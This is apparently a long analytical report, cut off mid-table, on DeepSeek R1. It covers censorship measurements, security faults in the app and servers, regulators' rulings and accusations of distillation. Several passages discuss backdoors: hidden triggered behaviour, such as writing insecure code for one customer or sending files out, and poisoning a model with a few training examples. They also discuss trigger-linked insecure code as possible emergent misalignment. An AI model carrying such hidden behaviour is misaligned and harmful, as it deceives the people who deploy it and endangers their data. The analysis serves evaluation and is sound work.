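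The low rate of blocking seems to conflict with the results of *R1dacted*. That earlier study's main results came from the full R1, and its distilled models hardly censored anything, which contradicts Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that it tested distilled models with stricter moderation. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies chose questions and defined censorship. R1 also reasoned about nearly every subject through the API, while the private copy usually skipped its reasoning. If DeepSeek's servers start the chain of thought automatically, that would explain the difference in reasoning, but neither study tested this.

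### Slanted answers in Chinese and American models

NIST reports that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese about China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

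The fourfold ratio reflects fairly low underlying rates. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. For every 100 questions on these subjects, V3.1 would therefore give about two or three more slanted answers than the American models in English, and nine or ten more in Chinese. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the company's server filters cannot have caused the difference.

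R1's May 2025 update appears to have made the censorship worse. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 answered only one of its questions (2%) satisfactorily, fewer than the January version, and that most of the other answers were evasive. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes R1-0528 as the most censored of the several Chinese models CAISI had tested by December. Companies running their own copies therefore had to choose between R1-0528's better security and the January version's lighter censorship.

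The language of a test can matter as much as the version of the model. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the September ones. In contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots in which questions in English, French and Japanese produced much the same results as questions in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often but did so plainly, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. A count of refusals would make DeepSeek look like the worst of the three, even though users who get a plain refusal at least know to look elsewhere.

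The slant extends to topics other than China. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was vague about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. CEPA also describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers repeated the Kremlin's talking points. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

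There is less evidence about newer DeepSeek models. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) summarises a *PNAS Nexus* study in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models more than 100 times. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was 22%, while no American model exceeded 10%. The Chinese models censored answers in English too. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, from DeepSeek's latest generation, gives no results on censorship.

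American models also have biases of this kind. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Graders rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were.

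Training data is a likely source of the censorship. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and focused on the material from China's state media. They trained Llama 2, whose original training data contained little or none of that material, on 6,400 state-scripted news stories. The retrained model gave the more pro-Beijing answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original. This experiment depended on open weights, as the researchers could not retrain GPT-4o or Claude in the same way. Similar data could partly explain V3's milder censorship, but R1's tendency to skip its reasoning and give a stock answer looks more like the result of later training.

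Osmonbekov also describes a report by Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten models from Chinese and American companies. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, did the same, and in one refusal about Xi, it noted that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

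Given these findings, an assessor should compare R1 with the bias in other models instead of assuming that an American model has none. R1 still differs from the American models tested, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3 flagged none of the 10,030 questions as harmful.

### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that R1 tended to write less secure code when a coding request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they had nothing to do with the code. Asking R1 political questions would not reveal this side effect.

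CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security. It combined each task with 121 variations of a background instruction, for example that the code was for a hospital or for a security company based in Taiwan. It sent every combination to each model five times, making $50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$ requests per model. A second language model rated the code from 1, exceptionally secure, to 5, critically vulnerable.

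In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable when nothing was added to the instruction. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% over the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, "up to 50%". CrowdStrike ran the full R1 outside DeepSeek's servers, so no filter was involved. The distilled Llama model often showed even stronger effects.

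The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. If it comes from a single variation, it rests on $50 \times 5 = 250$ programs, of which 68 were vulnerable. Treating these as independent, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.272 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.272 \pm 0.055,$$

or roughly 22% to 33%. The interval excludes the 19% baseline, but CrowdStrike tried 121 variations. Even if none of the words had any effect, about six would be expected to fall outside such an interval by chance, and the most extreme result is the one most likely to overstate the effect. CrowdStrike's broader finding is stronger evidence: it reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

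The grading adds some uncertainty too. CrowdStrike compared the second model's ratings with a person's on 85 programs and found the model 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Random mistakes would not create a difference between Tibet and the baseline, but mistakes that depended on the political words could. Those words might have appeared in the code, for example in a comment or a website name, and led the grader to rate it as less secure. Removing them before grading would address this.

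CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club also produced flaws, but less serious ones.

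R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In these cases it often reasoned at length and wrote a detailed plan before ending with a one-line refusal. *R1dacted* reported empty chains of thought instead, so R1's censorship does not always work the same way. The refusals also show that practical tasks can trigger censorship, even though translation and summarising did not.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that R1 learned to associate the words with something bad while learning to censor, and that this association carried over into its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to establish the cause. The words may instead have tended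 to appear near poor code or hostile text in the ordinary training data.

Because the weights are open, researchers could test these explanations by running the same tasks on V3, R1 and a version of R1 retrained to remove the censorship. The effect should be weaker in V3 and the retrained version than in R1 if political training caused it.

CrowdStrike sells security products, but it simply advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. It also warns that other models could react similarly to their own trigger words. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the result alongside the biases of xAI's chatbot Grok, though a developer would notice an overt political slant more easily than a missing login check.

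### Removing the censorship and inheriting it

Perplexity, an American AI search company, used R1's weights to make an uncensored version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. It identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, retrained R1 and published the new weights.

After the retraining, R1 1776 gave no refusals or stock answers when Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to it through Perplexity's API. They also compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, using their opening phrase to get the original to reason. OpenAI's o3 rated the original more accurate 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58.2% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square.

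These judges had to pick a winner each time, so the percentages do not show how many answers contained errors. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own technique. Still, the result is a reason to check a retrained model's factual accuracy as well as its refusals.

Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, also partly reversed the removal. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found that it refused none of the Chinese political subjects at full precision. After quantization, it refused ten groups of them and again produced an empty chain of thought in response to a question about Tiananmen Square.

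Rounding is a plausible explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parameter starts at 0.500, retraining moves it to 0.503, and quantization rounds every parameter to the nearest 0.01. The stored value is then 0.50, so the change is lost. If this happens to enough parameters, part of the old behaviour may return.

Perplexity had missed the problem because it evaluated the full-precision model but used the quantized one in its API. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues published their clean result in May, so they may have tested the repaired service. People who run models on their own hardware often quantize them to fit in memory, which could undo the retraining without their knowing it.

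Censorship can also spread to new models through distillation. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers added, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure rose to 95.5%, and the model also began to censor other Chinese political subjects. Its maths and science scores stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship.

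Models trained on R1's outputs don't always inherit its censorship. DeepSeek's own distilled models inherited very little on the same researchers' test. Whether the censorship carries over depends on what the training examples contain. It can also carry over without open weights, because DeepSeek lets API customers train models on R1's outputs.

On censorship, releasing the weights was therefore better than offering R1 only through an API. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, all R1 users would have faced the company's server filters as well as the model's own censorship, and Perplexity could not have retrained the model. Outsiders could still have audited the API, as Qiu and colleagues did, but they would have struggled to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters.

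The censorship mainly harms people who don't know they are using R1. Qiu and colleagues warn that products built on the weights can pass on DeepSeek's censorship without their users' knowledge. A school that buys a history tutor built on R1 may see only the vendor's name. To detect this censorship, the vendor would need to test the exact version it deploys, after any retraining and quantization, in every language the pupils use.

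## Inspections of the app and servers, and regulators' findings

A private copy of R1 keeps the censorship the model learned in training, but it runs without DeepSeek's app and servers, where investigators found other faults in early 2025. Each finding shows that a product had a fault on a particular date, but not how common such faults are in other AI products. Security companies chose to inspect DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous, so these cases alone can't show that its app was worse than its rivals'.

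### The open database

In January 2025 the security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's computers anyone could reach from the internet. It found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and developer documentation. Within minutes it also found a database that required no password and accepted commands from an ordinary web browser.

One table in the database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz reports that it only listed the database's contents.

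Logs record routine operations as well as conversations, and one message can produce several entries, so a million log entries does not mean a million conversations. Wiz did not estimate how many users the exposure affected. The logs began two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that the fault was unrelated to publishing R1's weights.

Wiz's staff messaged every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn account they could find or guess, according to Futurism. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek secured the database within an hour. In *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Satter quotes Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak on how simple the database was to find, so someone else may have found it earlier. Wiz did not establish how long the database had been open before its warning.

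### The iPhone app and the login page

On 6 February NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security tests for mobile apps, urged businesses to remove DeepSeek's iPhone app. The company had run the app on real phones and recorded what the app sent and where.

NowSecure's most alarming finding was that the app sent some data without encryption. Apple's operating system normally blocks this, but DeepSeek had turned the protection off. The unencrypted data described the phone and the installation, such as the language setting and operating system. In NowSecure's list of addresses the app contacted, the chat, login and message-history functions all used encrypted connections. An eavesdropper on a café's wireless network could therefore have learned about a customer's phone, but probably not read the conversation. NowSecure also warns in its summary that prompts were at risk, but its evidence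 on unencrypted traffic does not show this. The University of Waterloo's IT department reports in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that it had itself confirmed the lack of encryption.

Some of the app's encryption was also weak, because DeepSeek used an outdated method and wrote the key into the app. Anyone who extracted the key could decrypt the data. In the case NowSecure traced, the encryption protected only a user ID. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from the phone's storage, though an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone to do this.

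Data about a device can matter even when nobody reads the chats. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student, while the other has a new iPad on FirstNet, a mobile network for American emergency services, and would interest a spy much more. The app sent details of this kind to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, on an American firm's network, so a server's location alone doesn't show who can read the data.

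Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found heavily disguised code in the login page of DeepSeek's website. The code had links to login systems at China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that American regulators had refused permission to operate in the United States. The Associated Press gave the finding to two academic experts, who confirmed the links (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. One of the academics, Joel Reardon, thought the code probably ran only for some users or login methods.

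An ordinary explanation would fit these observations, since a Chinese website that lets people log in with a phone number has a reason to check the number with the phone company. Feroot's chief executive thought the code was hard to explain as an accident, but his company's announcement, *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025), claimed only that it could potentially send login details. By April, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asserted that DeepSeek sent Americans' data directly to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Neither Feroot nor the academics had observed such transfers.

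### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed that the company kept users' data in China, so European regulators could learn this without inspecting the app. The policy covered everything users typed, their chat histories and uploaded files, and information about their location, devices and networks. The legal question was whether DeepSeek had met the conditions for handling such data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Euroconsumers (2025), a consumer group, complained in January that DeepSeek had not appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires.

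Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted ten days after R1's release. In its order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it recounts that DeepSeek denied having entered the Italian market, said it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app had gone but that people in Italy could still use the website. It concluded that DeepSeek had broken several rules:

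- It had not properly answered the authority's questions (Article 31).
- Its privacy policy was in English only and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14).
- It had not given a specific legal basis for each use of personal data (Article 6).
- It had no representative in the EU (Article 27).
- It stored data in China without the security safeguards the GDPR requires (Article 32).

The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and kept its investigation open. The order has no end date, so it still applies in 2026 unless the Garante or a court has lifted it. It covers only DeepSeek's own service, so a company in Milan that runs the weights on its own server can continue to do so, though it has to follow the GDPR itself.

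South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission learned more about what happened to users' chats, partly from documents DeepSeek provided. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February, a month after launching it there, and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of these companies, Volcano Engine, the ByteDance affiliate that runs Volcengine, received the text of users' prompts as well as device data.

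DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission objected that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) quotes the head of the investigation, Nam Seok, who noted that services like ChatGPT also send data abroad. He faulted DeepSeek for doing so without informing users or asking their permission.

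The commission's estimate of 1.5 million affected users is probably too high. The app had about 50,000 users a day for about 30 days, and multiplying the two gives 1.5 million. That method counts a daily user 30 times. The true number is between 50,000 and 1.5 million, depending on how often people came back.

The investigation also cleared up a common complaint about DeepSeek's privacy policy, which had claimed the right to collect the pattern and rhythm of users' typing. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected this data anywhere and had added the clause while still designing the service. It then removed the clause. Some other faults were real, and DeepSeek fixed them during the investigation. It let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and it introduced age checks. It had previously claimed to exclude children under 14 but had not verified anyone's age.

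The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, establish a legal basis for transfers abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. The recommendations would bind the company only if it accepted them. It accepted some and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a regulatory database, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The entry cites material from a competition for good public administration, which is weaker evidence of compliance than a published follow-up inspection would be.

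Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for personal data sent to countries, such as China, that the EU has not found to protect data adequately. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to provide the safeguards, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from Germany. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025).

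That article requires the companies to review such a report, but leaves the decision to them. *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025), from the small European outlet Pulse-Z, reports that the app was still available in August, that Google did not intend to remove it, and that Apple had not answered. Unless either company has acted since, the notice has had no effect. Regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines, as heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out, but DeepSeek has no EU office from which to collect one.

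Kamp's legal argument is also open to dispute. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the Article 16 route shaky and argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers does not apply. A common argument for that view is that a transfer needs an organisation in Europe to export the data, whereas DeepSeek's users send their text straight to China themselves. Even if that chapter does not apply, DeepSeek would still have to follow the rest of the GDPR, including the security rules that the Garante cited.

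None of the three regulators announced evidence that the Chinese government had read anyone's chats. Kamp was concerned that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no effective legal remedy in China. This is a good reason not to send confidential material to the service, whether or not the government has read any chats.

### Bans on government devices

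Government bans on DeepSeek came quickly, but they are weak evidence about the company's conduct. A government that bans an app from its own phones is acting as an employer and doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. Benzinga, relaying Reuters, reported in February 2025 that Australia had banned DeepSeek from all government devices and that Taiwan had barred government departments from using its service. The South Korean government, some American states and the US military also restricted it. These reports don't show which restrictions remain in force in 2026.

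US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Fortune (2025) links the bill to Feroot's finding about China Mobile. By June, according to 9to5Mac, lawmakers were drafting a much wider measure that would stop federal agencies from using any AI developed in China.

An agency with an app ban could still run R1 on its own servers, where the faults in DeepSeek's app and database would not affect it. The wider measure would also prohibit private copies. The evidence about data storage does not apply to those copies, so supporters of the wider measure need to point to problems in the model itself, such as censorship or possible hidden behaviour.

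### Where a prompt goes

Suppose someone pastes a letter from their doctor into R1 and asks for an explanation. In early 2025 the letter would have taken this route through DeepSeek's app:

1. The app encrypted the letter and sent it to DeepSeek's servers, while sending details about the phone to Volcengine.
2. DeepSeek's filter and model processed the text, and the servers returned a reply.
3. DeepSeek stored the letter with the user's chat history in China. Chat text also went into internal logs like those that Wiz found.
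4. For users in South Korea, and perhaps elsewhere, DeepSeek passed the prompt on to Volcano Engine until April.
5. DeepSeek could use the text to develop and train its models. It added an opt-out in March.

If the same person uses an American company's product built on a copy of R1 at a US cloud provider, the letter goes to that company and then to the provider's servers, and DeepSeek receives nothing by default. The company and the provider may still keep logs, and either could leave a database open by mistake. American authorities may be able to demand the data, and a European user's letter has still left the EU.

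On the user's own machine, the program that runs R1 loads the weights and processes the letter in memory. The computer can be offline once the download is complete. The letter stays private unless the user adds something that sends it out, such as a web search tool or an online backup, so theft of the laptop would be a bigger danger than DeepSeek.

NowSecure told businesses to delete the app but recommended running the model through a host such as Microsoft or on their own hardware. Its only warning about doing so was that the built-in censorship would remain. None of these investigations recorded the network traffic of a self-hosted copy, so the case for its privacy is based on how such software works. Anyone with a copy can check whether it sends data out by monitoring the computer's connections, which is much easier than checking what DeepSeek does inside its data centres.

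### Whether open weights brought people to the app

Open weights could still have increased the number of people exposed to these faults if they made DeepSeek famous and most newcomers then chose the app. Let $N$ be the number of people who use the app, $s$ the share of them who would not have come without the open weights, and $D$ the number who use R1 elsewhere but would otherwise have used DeepSeek's service. Compared with an API-only release, the open weights change the number of exposed people by

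$$sN - D.$$

DeepSeek's app had about 50,000 daily users in South Korea. If publicity from the open weights had brought in 2% of them, a figure made up for illustration, that would be 1,000 people a day. The open weights would then have reduced overall exposure only if more than 1,000 people a day in South Korea used R1 elsewhere instead of going to DeepSeek. Because the app had so many users, even a small publicity effect could outweigh the benefit to people with private copies.

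The evidence suggests that $s$ was small. Krebs on Security (2025) attributes the surge of interest to reports that DeepSeek had matched the best chatbots with far fewer specialised chips. An API-only release with the same technical paper would have led to much the same reports, and the app would still have been free. But $s$ was probably not zero, since outside developers could try the weights and tell others about them. No survey asked users why they had installed the app, so the sign of $sN - D$ remains uncertain.

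Counting users also gives equal weight to a teenager asking for jokes and a hospital processing patient records. Organisations with confidential data have the strongest reasons to run their own copy. The open weights may therefore have brought more people to DeepSeek's servers while keeping some of the most sensitive data off them.

### Hidden behaviour in downloaded weights

Even a user who avoids DeepSeek's servers may worry that the company hid something in the weights. At least the weights cannot secretly send prompts to China on their own, because they are just numbers and cannot open an internet connection. The program that loads them can, so users should get it from a source they trust.

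A backdoor in the model is more plausible. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model has been trained to show only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Such a model might write sound code for most customers and insecure code for one government department. If it ran as an agent with access to email, it might send files to an outside address.

In a distillation experiment by Naseh and colleagues, a few censored training examples changed a model's answers about Taiwan without noticeably affecting its benchmark scores. A developer could presumably add a more harmful behaviour in a similar way.

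Evidence that R1 has a deliberate backdoor is much weaker. The closest is the insecure code that CrowdStrike linked to political words in prompts, but CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had intended it. NowSecure, Feroot and Wiz examined the app, the website and the servers, so their results don't show whether the model has a backdoor.

Testing cannot rule a backdoor out either. If a trigger appeared in one of every million prompts, a tester who tried 100,000 random prompts would have a chance of only

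$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

of meeting it even once. A tester who guesses what kind of trigger an attacker would choose could do much better, but a clean result would still depend on the guess.

Keeping R1 behind an API would not have removed this risk, because DeepSeek could put the same backdoor in a hosted model. It could also change that model at any time or give one customer a different version. A downloaded copy stays the same, so researchers can keep searching it. Meanwhile, an organisation can run its copy offline and have someone review the code the model writes.

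## Evidence on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

R1's weights do not show whose text DeepSeek trained the model on or whether it has a backdoor. Within ten days of the release, American officials were claiming that some of the text had come from OpenAI. If they were right, part of R1's ability was OpenAI's work, and OpenAI had helped put that ability into weights anyone can download by selling access to its models. The accusations have grown since then, but most of the newer ones concern models that did not exist in January 2025.

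### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. The simplest way is to train on the teacher's answers. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the replies, discards the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a question $x$ and a reply made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training reduces

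$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. The student picks up the teacher's facts and style, and some of its mistakes.

Training on reasoning traces works the same way, except that the saved text includes the teacher's chain of thought. This is more useful for building a reasoning model, because the student learns from the steps of working through a problem as well as from the final answer. This was hard with OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought. A developer could still prompt a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, but a plausible reconstruction isn't necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer.

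A developer can also have the teacher score the student's own answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training data need not include any of the teacher's prose, so the student could learn the teacher's standards without sounding like the teacher.

DeepSeek openly used all of these methods with its own models as teachers. It trained its six small models on examples written by R1. To train the model that scored R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare 66,000 pairs of replies, four times each. V3 also cleaned up the reasoning examples that R1 was first trained on. DeepSeek owned these models, so it didn't need permission. OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs, and DeepSeek is accused of doing so.

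A model can also learn from another model's answers without its developer intending it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years by then, so any company that collected web pages would have collected some.

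### What the providers' records can establish

To show that distillation from OpenAI explains R1, an accuser has to establish five things:

1. Someone collected a large number of replies from OpenAI's models.
2. That person worked for DeepSeek.
3. DeepSeek trained a model on the replies.
4. It did so in time for R1's release in January 2025.
5. The training made R1 noticeably better.

OpenAI and Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, keep records of who sent what to their servers. These records can be excellent evidence that someone collected the models' outputs, and of who did. DeepSeek trained its models on its own computers, so the providers could only infer whether it used those outputs in training.

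According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. This is the earliest reported observation, and it is the most relevant account evidence because the timing fits R1. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the logs, the number of requests or their contents, and the link to DeepSeek is unconfirmed.

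The content of the requests matters because companies send rivals' models many prompts for ordinary reasons. For its safety report, DeepSeek used GPT-4o to grade replies to more than a thousand questions, with and without jailbreaks. It did this after R1's release, but developers commonly use a strong model to grade a weaker one during testing. If the 2024 requests were for long worked solutions to maths problems, that would suggest the sender was collecting training data, whereas requests for marks out of ten could plausibly have been for testing, though a developer can train on marks too.

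David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but Fortune (2025) notes that he gave no details. His statement shows that the White House had accepted something like OpenAI's account, but it adds no evidence that outsiders can check. OpenAI took its complaint to Congress in a memo dated 12 February 2026, more than a year after R1's release.

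Anthropic gave much more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, and MiniMax for more than 13 million.

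Anthropic describes DeepSeek's accounts as working in step, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It says that request metadata led it to specific researchers at the company. Their prompts asked Claude to do three kinds of work:

- imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step;
- grade answers against a set of criteria, so that Claude acted as the judge in reinforcement learning;
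- suggest replies to politically sensitive questions that would be acceptable to censors.

These requests, particularly the first, are hard to explain as ordinary testing. Anthropic thinks the last kind probably helped DeepSeek train its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, an American model helped produce some of the behaviour that American officials criticise DeepSeek for.

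The 150,000 exchanges with Claude are far fewer than MiniMax's, but they could still have been useful. DeepSeek's helpfulness scorer needed at least $66{,}000 \times 4 = 264{,}000$ judgments from V3, and Claude could have supplied more than half that number if every exchange had been used for grading. R1-Zero's training was much larger. It used 512 responses in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, and ordinary programs checked them against known answers. At one response per exchange, Claude could have graded less than 3% of them.

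The main weakness of Anthropic's account as evidence about R1 is that Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign. The account also concerns Claude, so it is at most indirect evidence about OpenAI's models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has long supported export controls, and it argues that these findings strengthen the case for them. That interest is a reason to want the logs published, but it doesn't make the account false. If Anthropic had invented the activity it reported, it would probably have attributed more than 1% of it to DeepSeek.

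### A model that calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users got it to introduce itself as ChatGPT. The model could have learned this from ordinary web text, which included many conversations in which an assistant said it was ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore does not prove that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, although many people took it as proof.

Bayes' rule gives the weight such evidence deserves. Let $E$ be the observation that a model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, $D$ the hypothesis that its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and $W$ the hypothesis that it only absorbed them from the web. Then

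$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid W)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(W)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of deliberately distilled models would do this and 40% of other models would. The observation then multiplies the odds of deliberate distillation by 1.5, so someone who began at 50% should move to 60%. A careful distiller would also delete every reply that mentioned ChatGPT, which lowers $P(E \mid D)$ and makes the observation weaker evidence.

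General similarity in style has the same problem, and developers also deliberately copy stylistic habits from each other, such as short paragraphs and bulleted lists, because users like them. To show distillation, a similarity test would have to find something that DeepSeek could have got only from private replies.

OpenAI's records are private, but it could publish a random sample of the replies it sent to the suspect accounts, along with similar replies it had generated but never sent to anyone. Anyone could then run R1's public weights on both sets and compare the probabilities it gives to each. If R1 gave markedly higher probabilities to the sent replies, that would be good evidence that DeepSeek had trained on them. Finding no difference would be less informative, since DeepSeek might have rewritten the replies or used OpenAI's model only as a judge.

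### The government's list of models

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum called *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, or NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. It accused foreign entities, based mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo mainly proposed that companies and the government share information better. According to Fudan University's summary, the government would also explore ways to hold the foreign actors to account.

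The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other countries about models distilled from American ones. The cable named DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report carried by GMA News as *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. The memo and the cable are statements of policy, and the quoted parts of them contain no evidence about R1.

A joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026 looks more useful because it names the models DeepSeek allegedly copied. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They say DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. They list twelve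 models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

The release dates do not fit that claim.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Before R1 (20 January 2025)? | Before R1's update (28 May 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
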